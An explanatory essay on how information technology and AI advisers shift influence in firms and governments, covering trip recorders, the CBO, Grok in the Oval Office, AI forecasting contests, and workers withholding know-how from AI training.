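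By the early 1990s computers had become far more powerful, yet most managers still complained that they couldn't get the information they needed. Thomas Davenport, Robert Eccles and Laurence Prusak tried to explain why in *Information Politics* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1992), after studying how more than 25 companies managed information over two years. Many of the companies' efforts to share information had failed or were failing. They concluded that this was mainly because the companies had ignored the politics involved.

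The head of a shoe company recalled asking, on one of his first days, for a copy of every report that managers used. He received 23 the next day and understood none of them. Each department's reports were just as baffling to the other departments. Nobody had resisted his request, but he still needed the people who wrote the reports to explain them.

Davenport, Eccles and Prusak describe five ways in which firms govern information, mostly named after forms of government:

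| Model | Who controls information |
|---|---|
| Technocratic utopianism | Specialists try to catalogue all the firm's data and expect technology to solve the remaining problems |
| Anarchy | Everyone finds and keeps their own |
| Feudalism | Each department controls its own and tells the centre little |
| Monarchy | Top managers decide what to collect and how to report it |
| Federalism | Departments negotiate over what to share and what the terms mean |

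"Information Politics" (1992) argues that monarchy and federalism work better than feudalism and technocratic utopianism as ways of managing a company's information. Moving from feudalism to monarchy shifts the power that comes from holding information from department heads to the chief executive. Under federalism, department heads keep some of that power but have to use it in bargaining.

According to MIT Sloan Management Review's summary of the research, technology that was supposed to make information flow freely had the opposite effect, because information became the firm's "currency" and was too valuable for most managers to give away. Suppose a sales manager keeps the only reliable list of what customers plan to buy. Once the firm has software that can turn the list into a production plan, the factory and the finance department both want the list, and the manager can ask for something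 in return. The manager would lose that advantage by putting the list in a shared database. Crozier's maintenance workers had a similar reason to keep repair instructions off the shop floor.

This evidence is the researchers' own judgements about companies they visited, with no comparison group, so it can't show how much hoarding increased. But it does identify a condition for hoarding to work. The new system has to need the information holder's help, as it does when the sales manager has to type in the list.

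### Truck drivers and the trip recorder

Until the late 1980s, American trucking companies knew little about what a truck did after it left the yard, except whether it arrived on time. A driver could speed for a few hours, which wore out the engine faster, then take a long break and still arrive on time without the company learning about the speeding or the break.

Because companies couldn't see how drivers treated a truck, some used drivers who owned their trucks, since owners pay for the wear. This in effect gave drivers formal authority over the truck, including where it went, and they often refused or haggled over loads for the return journey. An owner could just drive off, while an employee who quit far from home would have to find another way back.

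The trip recorder, which cost about $500 in 1992, removed much of that reason. It logged a truck's speed, acceleration and fuel use, and the driver handed over the data after returning to base. A more expensive on-board computer also sent the truck's location to the company and carried short messages.

In *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (2004), Baker and Hubbard compared census surveys of 19,308 trucks in 1987 and 35,204 in 1992. Hardly any trucks had on-board computers in 1987, but about a fifth did in 1992. Over the same period, the share of trucks driven by their owners fell from 14.6% to 10.1%. Among trucks that usually worked more than 200 miles from base, where drivers had the most opportunity to speed and rest, the share fell from 21.1% to 13.9%.

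The surveys didn't follow the same trucks over time, so Baker and Hubbard compared narrow segments of the industry, such as long-distance food deliveries in refrigerated vans based in California. Driver ownership tended to fall most in the segments that adopted the most computers. To test whether the computers were a cause, they looked at cargoes that encourage adoption for reasons unrelated to who owns the truck. Companies carrying petroleum or chemicals, for example, may want to prove to insurers that their trucks are driven safely. Baker and Hubbard conclude that on-board computers explain between a quarter and a half of the fall in driver ownership.

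That range depends on the method. A simpler calculation that included every segment produced only a small effect, which could have been due to chance. Baker and Hubbard argue that this calculation understates the effect, because nearly half of the segments had no owner-drivers in either year and so couldn't lose any.

Fuel use gives some support to their explanation. On long hauls, trucks with trip recorders got more miles per gallon than trucks without them, by 0.29 when employees drove and 0.13 when owners did. The recorders' data also help mechanics, which could improve mileage for both groups, so the employees' extra gain of 0.16 probably reflects more careful driving by people who knew the company would see the record. That extra gain would save about $620 a year on a truck that travelled 100,000 miles, more than the recorder cost. The difference between the two groups is statistically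 weak, partly because so few owners had recorders.

The companies gained control of more trucks, and drivers as a group lost some of their independence. The surveys counted trucks rather than people, so they can't show whether individual owners sold their trucks and became employees, or what happened to their pay. Computers reduced driver ownership less where companies had little to gain from controlling the truck, as in logging and livestock hauling, where trailers usually come back empty and there is no return load to argue about.

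The more expensive on-board computers also changed who hauled goods, and even within this one industry, who gained work depended on the computers' features. Baker and Hubbard's *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, a companion paper covering 1987 to 1997, examines whether firms with goods to move used their own trucks or hired a trucking company. Monitoring features pushed work towards firms' own fleets, while features that help dispatchers find the best use for each truck pushed it towards trucking companies.

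### Looking things up and asking the boss

A trip recorder lets the boss see what the subordinate is doing, but other technology gives the subordinate information that only the boss or an expert used to have. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the difference with ambassadors and nurses. A century ago, an ambassador in a distant country could decide questions of war and peace because asking the government at home took too long. Better communication moved those decisions to ministers. Nurses can now diagnose many complaints that once needed a highly skilled doctor, because medical information is easier to get.

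In their model, employees learn to handle common problems and refer rare ones upwards. It is worth learning to handle a kind of problem if

number of times it comes up × cost of asking > cost of learning.

Suppose a plant manager faces five kinds of problem, which come up 40, 20, 15, 10 and 5 times a year. Learning to handle each kind costs 1,000 a year, and each question to headquarters costs 80. The manager should learn to handle the three most common kinds and ask about the other two. The table shows what happens if either cost halves.

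| | Cost of learning | Cost of asking | Decisions by plant manager | Decisions by headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1,000 | 80 | 75 | 15 |
| Information is cheaper | 500 | 80 | 85 | 5 |
| Communication is cheaper | 1,000 | 40 | 40 | 50 |

To test this, Bloom and colleagues used 2006 interviews with plant managers at about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. Interviewers asked how much the managers could invest without permission, and who decided about hiring, new products and marketing. The researchers then matched the answers to data on each firm's software and networks. To study easier access to information, they looked at enterprise resource planning, software that puts a company's orders, stocks, machine failures and finances in one place. For easier communication, they looked at intranets, the private networks that connect a company's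 sites.

Plant managers had about 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy in firms with the planning software, and almost exactly that much less in firms with intranets. Headquarters could also see the planning data, so having better information did not, on average, lead it to make more of the decisions. This supports Goldfarb's suggestion that AI could weaken specialists at head office.

Firms choose their own software, and those that already trusted their plant managers might have been more inclined to choose planning systems. Bloom and colleagues therefore retested their results using two outside influences on that choice. Firms closer to Walldorf in Germany, where the leading supplier, SAP, is based, were more likely to have the software, and high telephone-line prices made intranets less attractive in some countries. Both tests found effects in the same direction as before, but larger.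 However, the researchers admit that the influences were weaker than they would have liked. When they ran both tests together, only the result for planning software remained, and the evidence for it was fairly weak.

Bloom and colleagues found a similar pattern in factories. Where firms had computer-aided design and manufacturing tools, workers were more likely to decide their own tasks and pace, and slightly more people reported directly to each plant manager. This suggests that middle management can also shrink because workers who can solve their own problems need fewer supervisors, which is nearly the opposite of the centralisation that Leavitt and Whisler expected. But the effect was tiny, since a 60% increase in the use of these tools would add only about 0.4% to the number of people reporting to each manager. Bloom and colleagues also cite research that attributes the removal of management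 layers more to competition between firms than to computers.

### Congress hires its own analysts

The United States Congress ended its dependence on the president for budget information by setting up the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). A 1921 law had made the president responsible for proposing a yearly budget and created a Bureau of the Budget to prepare it. The law also gave the president more control over budget information, according to a CBO history, while Congress had no means of producing its own. In 1974 President Richard Nixon threatened to withhold money that Congress had voted for programmes he disliked. Congress responded with a new budget law that created the CBO, which opened in February 1975 under the economist Alice Rivlin.

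The Congressional Budget Office works for every congressional committee, but mainly for the two Budget Committees. It says it offers an alternative to figures from the president's budget office and other executive agencies. The president's staff kept their data and expertise but lost the advantage of being the only people with an estimate.

An expert quoted in Time's *This Is Why the Congressional Budget Office Was Created* (2017) says the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimates have become a powerful check on the presidency. It is hard to say how much of that power comes from information, because the 1974 law that created the office also gave Congress more formal authority. It restricted the president's ability to withhold money and created the Budget Committees. The office would have been much less useful to a legislature that couldn't amend the budget.

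The Congressional Budget Office's analysts gained influence too. Few members of Congress can check an economic model, so they rely on the office's staff much as they used to rely on the president's. Members are still better off than before because Congress sets the office's priorities and they can compare its estimates with the president's.

### How AI differs from these tools

In all these cases, people who could act on the new information gained influence, and they weren't always at the top. Trucking companies could stop using owner-drivers, plant managers could approve an investment, and Congress could vote. People who lost a monopoly on information usually kept some influence, either because the new source left out something they knew or because they had another kind of power. None of the studies followed them long enough to show whether they later recovered what they had lost.

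AI systems can interpret information as well as deliver it. A trip recorder logs a few measurements its makers chose in advance, and someone still has to work out what they mean. The head of the shoe company could now ask an AI system to explain all twenty-three reports that afternoon, and then ask why two of them disagreed.

The trip recorder was harder to fool than an AI system, because it measured the truck directly, while an AI system often relies on what people write. Analysts at the Congressional Budget Office took years to build a reputation. A member of Congress can get a cost estimate from an AI system in minutes, but opponents have no particular reason to accept it.

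AI also makes both learning and asking easier, and the two effects can cancel out. If each takes half the effort in the plant manager example, the same three kinds of problem are still worth learning, and the manager still makes 75 of the 90 decisions. A company may therefore move decisions down to its plant managers if it gives them a good AI adviser, or up to headquarters if it uses AI to summarise every plant's problems for headquarters staff.

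Bloom and colleagues also consider what happens when a machine takes over the most common problems completely, which would hurt the plant manager under either arrangement. In the example, the manager would lose the 40 most frequent decisions and keep 35, while headquarters would still make its 15. They found no sign of this in the software that factories used before 2006, which mostly helped people decide. An AI system can either help the plant manager decide or make the decision itself, and headquarters will usually choose which.

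## Where decision-makers now ask an AI instead of people

Leaders take most of their advice in private, so public evidence of how much advice now comes from AI is patchy. That evidence comes from leaks, governments that want to advertise savings, and companies that sell AI. In some known cases an AI system replaced a person, and in others people checked its work. Often leaders seem only to have added AI to their existing advisers, though outsiders can rarely tell whom else they asked.

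### Grok in the Oval Office

The best-known case involves President Donald Trump and Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026), a TIME profile, reported that Musk visited the Oval Office in December 2025 and that Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy. Trump also asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was there, Grok answered that Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. The Daily Beast's *Jaw-Dropping Way Trump, 80, Got Talked Into a War Is Leaked* quotes the profile as saying that Trump "came away thinking Grok was ingenious".

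US forces captured Maduro in January 2026. *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (The Korea Times) points out that no evidence shows the chatbot determined the operation. The United States was already putting heavy pressure on Maduro around the time of the meeting. *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that this included a maritime blockade and a decision to designate his government a terrorist organisation.

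A president with the same question would once have asked diplomats, the intelligence agencies' Venezuela analysts or Venezuelan exiles. Trump may have asked them too. The published accounts don't say that he stopped listening to any of them, so as far as outsiders can tell, Grok added to these sources of advice without replacing any. Musk most clearly gained. He had left his government job seven months earlier and now spent hours with the president while they used his product. That fits the view that influence passes to the people behind an AI system, but nobody has shown that Musk shaped Grok's answer about Venezuela.

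Grok's answer seems to have been right. Venezuelans celebrated in large numbers after the capture, according to a Euronews report cited by IBTimes UK. But the question was fairly easy, and a specialist on the country would probably have said the same. The following year was much harder to predict. By October, The Daily Beast notes, Venezuelans still had not had a chance to vote in free elections. A good human adviser might have raised what would happen later without the president asking. Grok might have too, but nobody has published the conversation.

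### Congress asks for the chats

On 28 October 2026 Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, wrote to Trump to ask whether the story was true (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026). They complained that he had consulted Grok but not Congress before sending troops to Venezuela. They also argued that anything he or his staff typed into a chatbot for official purposes, and every answer, belongs to the United States and that the law requires the White House to keep it.

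The complaint about Congress concerns formal authority more than information. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and members would have the same right to a say even if none of them knew anything about Venezuela. A chatbot can't take over that power by answering questions well. The diplomats and analysts had more influence to lose to Grok, but they are in no position to send the president a public letter about it.

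Raskin and Garcia also wanted a closed-door briefing by 11 November. Their questions, which MeriTalk lists, show how little Congress knew about the White House's use of AI. They asked whether the White House keeps records of conversations on commercial chatbots, whether the companies can store those conversations or train models on them, and what stops staff from entering classified information. They also asked how Trump himself uses chatbots, including in front of outsiders such as Musk.

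A White House official replied, through the news site Nextgov, that the administration "preserves all required records in accordance with the law". That offers limited reassurance, because the administration disputes that the law requires much. In April the Justice Department declared the Presidential Records Act of 1978 unconstitutional. A federal judge disagreed and ordered White House staff to keep preserving records, but the order doesn't apply to Trump, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act*. The administration appealed. *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* (Foretek, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 16 October, the appeal judges pressed the administration's lawyer to say where the president's authority over his papers would end.

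The administration told the court that keeping every record could discourage advisers from speaking honestly to the president, according to KJZZ's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026). This concern is reasonable for human advisers, who have careers and reputations to protect, but much weaker for a chatbot, which has neither. Still, a president who expects historians to read the chats may ask fewer awkward questions.

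There seems to be no public report that the briefing took place. Raskin and Garcia could not force the White House to give one because their party was in the minority. Their party then won both chambers in the November elections and can issue subpoenas from 3 January 2027. *Trump administration use of encrypted messaging apps like Signal is scrutinized* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that on 20 November Raskin demanded that five agencies preserve messages on apps such as Signal. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) gives a running list of what lawmakers say they will investigate. Its entries from 23 November to 1 December include a letter that Raskin and Garcia signed about the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, but nothing more about Grok.

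### Fifty thousand responses for £240

The British government has published figures on Consult, a tool that sorts responses to public consultations into themes. By these figures, it sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. Civil servants or contractors would once have read the responses and written the themes themselves. Now some of them, or people like them, check the tool's work instead.

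The saving is large, since each response cost less than half a penny to process. But 22 hours divided among 50,000 responses is about a second and a half each, so the experts can't have read them all. They could check whether the themes looked sensible and whether a sample of responses fitted those themes, which would catch common mistakes but miss most rare ones.

Suppose that 50 of the 50,000 responses describe a danger nobody in the ministry has thought of, and the tool files them under a vague heading such as "other safety concerns". If the experts use their 22 hours to read 500 responses at random, they have about two and a half minutes for each. The chance that they see none of the 50 is

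(1 − 0.001)^500 ≈ 0.61.

So officials would probably never learn of the danger, even if they checked every response in their sample perfectly. They would do better to spend some of their checking time on responses that fit the tool's themes badly, since those are more likely to contain new arguments.

The published figures measure speed and cost, which are easy to count. To find out which views the tool misses, independent researchers would have to read a whole consultation by hand, list the unusual arguments and count how many appear in the tool's themes. Measuring overall accuracy would not be enough, because the tool could sort 99.9% of responses correctly and still lose all 50 warnings. Such losses matter more when campaigners flood a consultation, because the rare response with a new fact is then the most useful one.

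Consult also shifts a little influence within the ministry towards whoever sets up the tool. An official who had spent three months reading the public's letters could tell the minister that a summary was misleading, but the people who check the tool's work know less than that official did.

### When the human adviser has asked a chatbot

Sometimes a decision-maker consults a person and gets an AI system's answer without knowing it. In 2026 the US military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Forces were preparing to intercept the ship when officials discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. CNN first reported the incident. In a letter published by House Judiciary Committee Democrats, Raskin and Garcia cite it as a mistake that could have started a war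 with China.

The analyst kept the job, and kept the influence that went with it until the mistake came out. The AI system replaced only the part of the work that made the analyst worth listening to, which was finding out what was on the ship. The commanders presumably trusted the report because an intelligence analyst had written it. They would have had good reason to be more careful with the same claim from a chatbot. Other officials checked the claim only after the military had begun to act on it.

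Raskin and Garcia also cite a Bloomberg report that too much reliance on AI contributed to a US strike on an Iranian school, which killed at least 123 children. They don't explain what the AI supplied or whose work it replaced, so the strike is stronger evidence of the harm a mistake can do than of who has lost influence.

Hidden use of this kind may be more common than open substitution, because an adviser can start it without anyone's permission. It is also harder to count, and official adoption figures help little because they do not show whether a department uses a chatbot to tidy its emails or to choose its policies. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports, for example, that the US health department, the Treasury and the government's personnel office all use Grok to some extent. The National Archives has told agencies to keep AI results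 as records if they rely on them to make decisions. If analysts followed that guidance, their superiors could at least see which parts of a report came from AI.

An AI analysed departments' bids in the British Spending Review. Treasury officials would once have done that analysis, and may still have done most of it this time. The published accounts don't make clear how much the AI's analysis changed what any department received.

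### Investors who act on the forecast

AI has most clearly replaced people at companies that bet their own money. FutureSearch, a firm that builds AI forecasters, looks for questions on the prediction market Kalshi where the market's odds differ from its AI's forecast, and bets according to the forecast. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that this raised the value of a $100,000 portfolio by 6% between June and September 2026. A developer of Preseen, a rival system, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months.

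Investors would once have got these forecasts from a human analyst. Here the AI replaces the analyst, since an investor has nobody else to convince. The results are easy to check because each bet either pays or doesn't, but they may not be typical. The $35 bettor had the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and reporters tend to write about winners. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes another founder whose firm was beating the stock market by 25%, and says this could be luck, though the firm had similar results on two prediction markets.

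Elsewhere in business the evidence is thinner, as with the Saudi entrepreneurs and investors who reportedly use AI in place of consultants.

### Professional forecasters against bots

Whether AI *should* replace expert advisers depends partly on how good its advice is. Forecasting allows a fairer test than most kinds of advice, because people and machines can answer the same questions before anyone knows the result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. In the table, a score of zero would mean that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better.

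| Season | Bot team's score per question | Was the professionals' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The latest gap is tiny. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The bots' improvement since spring is also too small to mean much, but the change since mid-2025 is hard to dismiss. In September, for the first time, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to anyone. Other AIs came second and fifth.

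When Wilson ranked everyone individually, professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. But a minister would have to know in advance which professionals to hire. Choosing the right bot matters just as much, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far behind the team of the best ten. An office that picks an AI forecaster because it came with its software should not expect the results in the table.

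Few ministers ever had a professional forecaster. They relied on ordinary officials, whose forecasts may be much worse than an AI's. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study which found that superforecasters, the most accurate people in forecasting contests, could predict events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters could predict events 60 days away. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that AI matched superforecasters on the institute's own set of questions. So an official who mainly contributes well-informed guesses about next year's election or oil price probably has less to offer than a good AI system.

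Much of the bots' advantage comes from reading. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a newsletter article by a forecaster who works with Preseen, estimates that an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take the forecaster a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. The forecaster accepts that AI lacks the tacit knowledge people get from living, but now thinks this knowledge matters less than it once seemed to. People often use judgement because a full analysis would take too long, and an AI can do that analysis in the time available.

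### What a forecasting question leaves out

These contests compare two groups of outsiders working largely from public information, so a tie doesn't show that AI can replace an ambassador who had dinner with the finance minister last night. Even if the ambassador is a mediocre forecaster, they might have learned something at that dinner that changes the forecast.

A contest also needs a question that somebody can settle later. Alexander tried FutureSearch's system on a new philanthropic project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. To score a forecast about such a project, someone must first decide what counts as success, and by when. If the question is whether flu cases will fall by half in ten years, a project that ended colds but not flu would count as a failure. So the official who drafts the question can influence the answer a good deal, even if the AI's forecast is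 honest.

Decisions add a further difficulty because a minister needs to know what would happen under each option but can see the result of only one. Suppose an AI system estimates a 70% chance that waiting times will rise if the minister closes a hospital and a 40% chance if it stays open. If the minister keeps it open, people can later check the 40% forecast against what happened, but they can never check the 70% forecast, even though the choice depended on the difference between the two. A long record of accurate forecasts gives some reason to trust that difference, but an AI could be very good at predicting what governments will do and what will follow, and still be poor at predicting what would have happened if they had acted otherwise. Experiments could help where a ministry has many hospitals and can vary its policy among them, but they can't help a president decide whether to order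 a single military operation.

Someone also has to decide which questions are worth asking. Trump asked Grok whether Venezuelans would celebrate, and it correctly answered that they would. An expert on Venezuela would have been most useful for raising questions he didn't think of, a skill that no forecasting contest scores.

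## Whether people can keep what they know from AI systems

If an AI system can't yet raise the questions a good adviser would, the adviser has a reason to stop it from learning how. The maintenance workers Crozier studied protected their knowledge by keeping it off paper. This is harder for people who work on computers, because their emails, calls and clicks leave records that an employer can use to train an AI system. Their silence also achieves little if a colleague with the same knowledge is willing to share it.

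### What workers think they know

For *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) surveyed 1,039 employed Americans early in 2025. They asked whether people had knowledge that was not in their employer's manuals, training materials or stored messages, and that the employer would lose if they left. More than 80% thought they had at least some such knowledge in dealing with clients, managing projects and analysing data, and at least 40% thought they had a lot. About 60% had work-related information in private emails or chats, and about as many had some in the history of their personal AI accounts.

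These figures are probably too high. The question invites people to describe themselves as valuable, and nobody checked whether their employers would miss what they know. Surveys of hoarding need even more caution when they come from companies that sell software for storing staff knowledge, because those companies profit if hoarding looks common. A question such as "Have you ever kept useful information from a colleague?" would count both someone who kept quiet about a planned redundancy and someone who hides repair instructions.

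Of the respondents, 82% believed their employer collected figures on their performance, 70% that it monitored their communications and 26% that it captured their screens. An AI system may learn things from these records that the workers don't realise they have revealed, much as Polanyi's apprentices learned from watching their masters.

### Refusing ten dollars

In a March 2026 version of the study, the economists tested whether people would give up money to protect what they know. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* describes the experiment. The 971 participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. A randomly chosen half watched a video explaining that AI systems can learn from records of people's work, including the participants' own survey answers. The other half watched a matching video that left this out.

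The researchers then offered a $10 bonus for the right to use each person's past survey data. In the group that had learned about AI training, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the others. Those who had learned about it were also less willing to take part in future surveys at their existing pay. An AI system that imitates survey respondents could take over this work, so the participants had a reason to refuse.

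People's refusals of $10 are better evidence than their predictions of what they would do. But 59% of the informed group still sold their data, and the size of the effect seems to depend a lot on how researchers ask. In the 2025 version, Cullen and colleagues just asked for permission to use that day's answers, and the video reduced willingness by only about 3%. The video had a larger effect on what people said they would do in their main jobs, where an index of unwillingness to share knowledge rose by 35%. There was no clear evidence that monitoring would also make them slow down or do worse work.

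### Sharing with a colleague or with an AI

Some of this reluctance might have little to do with AI, since people also keep things from each other. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) separated reluctance to share with AI from reluctance to share with people by asking 61 professionals to share the same kind of knowledge with one or the other.

Each participant worked through a realistic problem from their own occupation. Human resources staff, for example, had to respond to an employee who complained about a manager but didn't want the complaint on file. Participants wrote down what they would do and why, then discussed it with two simulated coworkers. An AI model turned all this into a "skill", a set of instructions that others could reuse, and the participants corrected it. Finally, they decided whether an organisation could store the material for reuse.

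Of the 31 people whose knowledge would go to other professionals, 30 (96.8%) agreed to release it, compared with 23 of the 30 (76.7%) whose knowledge would go to AI systems. A gap this large would be unlikely if the recipient made no difference, but its true size is very uncertain because the study had so few participants. Most participants released either everything or nothing. Among those who agreed, Song and colleagues found no clear difference between the groups in the kinds of material they released.

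The AI group also expected to lose more of the influence that came from their expertise, averaging 4.07 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 3.10 for the group sharing with professionals. Five people in the AI group mentioned the risk that AI would replace them, compared with one in the professionals group. More people in the professionals group mentioned helping others, and one saw "no reason to gatekeep my sales tactics".

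Employers could make sharing with AI more attractive by crediting contributors and letting them correct or withdraw their material. Both offers appealed more to the AI group than to the other group. But credit doesn't restore contributors' bargaining position, and withdrawal may come too late. Britain's Institute for the Future of Work warns that people can't take back what a model has learned from them.

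Three-quarters of the AI group agreed to share, though they were free to refuse. This may overstate people's willingness, because the study paid them and their jobs didn't depend on the answer, but a real employer may not give workers a choice.

### Why a worker would hold back

Cullen and colleagues also built a model of this choice, with one firm, several workers and two periods. In the first period, the workers use what they know while the firm records them and trains an AI system on the records. In the second, the firm bargains with the workers again, but it can now leave a post empty and have the AI do some of the work.

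The firm can't write a contract for knowledge it doesn't know a worker has, so it pays the same wage in the first period whatever the worker reveals. Neither side can commit itself to a wage for the second. When they bargain again, the worker gets a share of what the firm gains by employing them:

second-period wage = γ × (θ − α), or nothing if α is larger than θ.

Here θ is what the worker can produce, α is what the AI could produce if the post were empty, and γ is the worker's share, which depends on bargaining strength. Without AI, α is zero and the worker earns γθ in both periods. With AI, anything the worker reveals in the first period can raise α and reduce the second-period wage. A worker who expects this may leave things out of the documentation, move conversations off monitored channels or put misleading material into the records. These steps take effort and reduce what the worker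 produces now.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two support workers know the same things. Each can produce 100 per period and is paid half of what the firm gains by employing them, so without AI each earns 50. The AI copies whichever worker reveals more and can do 80% of what it has seen. If either worker reveals everything, the AI can produce 80 in each job without a worker. Employing someone then adds only 20, so both workers' wages fall to 10.

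Suppose each worker can hold back half of their knowledge in the first period, at a personal cost of 5. If both do, the AI reaches only 40 and each worker later earns half of 60, or 30. The table shows one worker's second-period wage minus the cost of holding back.

| | Colleague reveals everything | Colleague holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Worker reveals everything | 10 | 10 |
| Worker holds back | 5 | 25 |

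A worker gains from holding back only if the colleague does too. More generally, workers in the model gain less from withholding when their colleagues have already revealed a lot. A worker who is the only person with some piece of knowledge can choose between 10 and 25 without considering what anyone else does.

Workers who withhold what they know are still worse off than they were before. Even when both withhold, they end up with 25 instead of 50, and the firm will pay them less in the first period because it expects less work. Cullen and colleagues show that if workers can withhold at no cost, they reveal nothing, the AI learns nothing, and everyone, including the firm, is worse off than if the technology didn't exist. The firm would then do better to promise never to train an AI on its workers' records, provided the workers believed the promise.

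### Selling data alone or together

In the 2025 survey, Cullen and colleagues asked people who had watched the video about AI training which rules they would like. About 70% favoured a right to control and sell their own work data, more than favoured joint ownership or a ban on using the data for AI.

In the model, this right ends withholding. If a worker and the firm fail to agree in the second period, the firm can't use that worker's data, so revealing more never weakens the worker's own position, though it can weaken other workers' positions. In the example, the firm can refuse to deal with one support worker because the other has sold it the same knowledge. The AI is still worth 80 without the first worker's data, so the firm offers that worker 10. It can then make the other worker the same offer for the same reason.

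Joint ownership removes the firm's alternative, because if the two workers bargain together and talks break down, the firm has no workers and no data. The table gives each worker's second-period wage in the example, first with an AI worth 80 per post and then with a better one worth 120.

| Who controls the data | AI worth 80 | AI worth 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because there is no AI | 50 | 50 |
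| The firm, if workers reveal everything | 10 | 0 |
| Each worker separately | 10 | 0 |
| Both workers jointly | 50 | 60 |

With the better AI, the two posts produce 240 instead of 200. Workers who bargain jointly get half of that, and the firm also does better than it would without AI. With separate ownership, the firm keeps all 240. For three or more identical workers whose knowledge is fully interchangeable, Cullen and colleagues prove that separate ownership makes each worker worse off over both periods together than if there were no AI. This is true even if the workers have all the bargaining power. (With only two, the firm may pay extra at first to get a second source of data.)

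The 2025 survey offers slight evidence that people feel this competition. Cullen and colleagues asked participants what they would charge for a 100-minute survey to train an AI version of themselves. Those who had learned about AI training asked for $13 more than the others. When the researchers added that they might use someone else's data if the price was too high, the difference shrank to $4. Both figures are too uncertain to be strong evidence, but they are consistent with the direction the model predicts.

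Joint ownership would be harder to run in practice than in the model. A skilled worker's records are worth more than a beginner's, and the workers would have to agree on how to split the money. Employers would argue that the data belongs to them because staff produced it on company time with company equipment, and American law mostly supports them.

The model also includes only one firm. Suppose an AI company has learned the same job from another firm's staff and sells a system worth 80 per post. If the two workers withdraw all their data, their employer can still get 160 from that system. The workers can bargain only over the remaining 40, so each one's wage falls back to 10. For common skills, an agreement to withhold data would therefore have to cover most of an occupation.

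The model is about pay, but much the same reasoning should apply to influence over decisions. If head office can get a branch manager's likely advice from an AI trained on a neighbouring manager's emails, it has less reason to offer either manager a say in return for their help.

### Know-how that employers get anyway

Employers collect much of this knowledge before workers decide whether to share it. Cullen and colleagues cite a 2024 OECD survey in which about 90% of American firms reported monitoring their workers in some way. Three-quarters collected data through monitoring, and nine in ten of those gave workers no way to opt out.

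Customer support shows most clearly what an employer can do with such records. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) describes a company that gave more than 5,000 support workers an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats with customers. The assistant had learned from records of earlier chats, including those of the best performers. With the assistant, workers solved about 15% more problems per hour on average. Newer and less skilled workers improved most, while the best workers became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

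The best workers had passed on much of their skill just by doing their jobs on a system that kept records. A newcomer with the assistant has less need to ask them for help. The study measured work done rather than influence, so it can't show whether managers stopped consulting them. The study also didn't capture everything the best workers knew, such as how they might deal with a fault nobody had reported yet.

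Video records may do something similar for manual skills. Cullen and colleagues describe a surgical robot that learned to stitch from recordings of operations. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) uses the term "expertise capture" for an employer's AI system absorbing know-how that a worker applied on the job. A worker who leaves still has the knowledge, but the company has it too.

### Recording keystrokes at Meta

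Meta, the owner of Facebook, tried to collect this kind of data on purpose. In April 2026 it told US employees that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in approved work programs, and take occasional screenshots. It wanted to teach AI agents to use a computer as people do. According to Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’*, the most popular reply on the company's internal site asked how to opt out. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, answered that employees could not opt out on a work laptop.

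More than 1,800 Meta employees signed a petition against the company's recording programme. They worried about passwords and immigration papers, and some feared they were training their replacements. In June, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to half an hour at a time. They could also ask for a permanent exemption, although Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought Meta was unlikely to grant every request.

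Later that month, an engineer discovered that people across the company could open the collected data, which included private conversations. Meta switched the programme off within hours. In September, Mathur (2026) reported in *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* that the company described the programme as suspended rather than cancelled and indicated that it would be optional if it returned.

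The employees' protest seems to have achieved less than the "historic win" one campaigner claimed, since the petition was followed by half-hour pauses and only the leak stopped the recording. But the protest probably made the leak more embarrassing, and it may help explain why Meta offered to make any future programme optional.

Meta had been collecting data for about two months by then. Accounts differ on how useful the data was. NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI But It Didn't* cites a Business Insider report that a manager said in July that the data had not been used in the latest models, while Bosworth told staff it had been more useful than expected. Meta has not explained what it did with the data.

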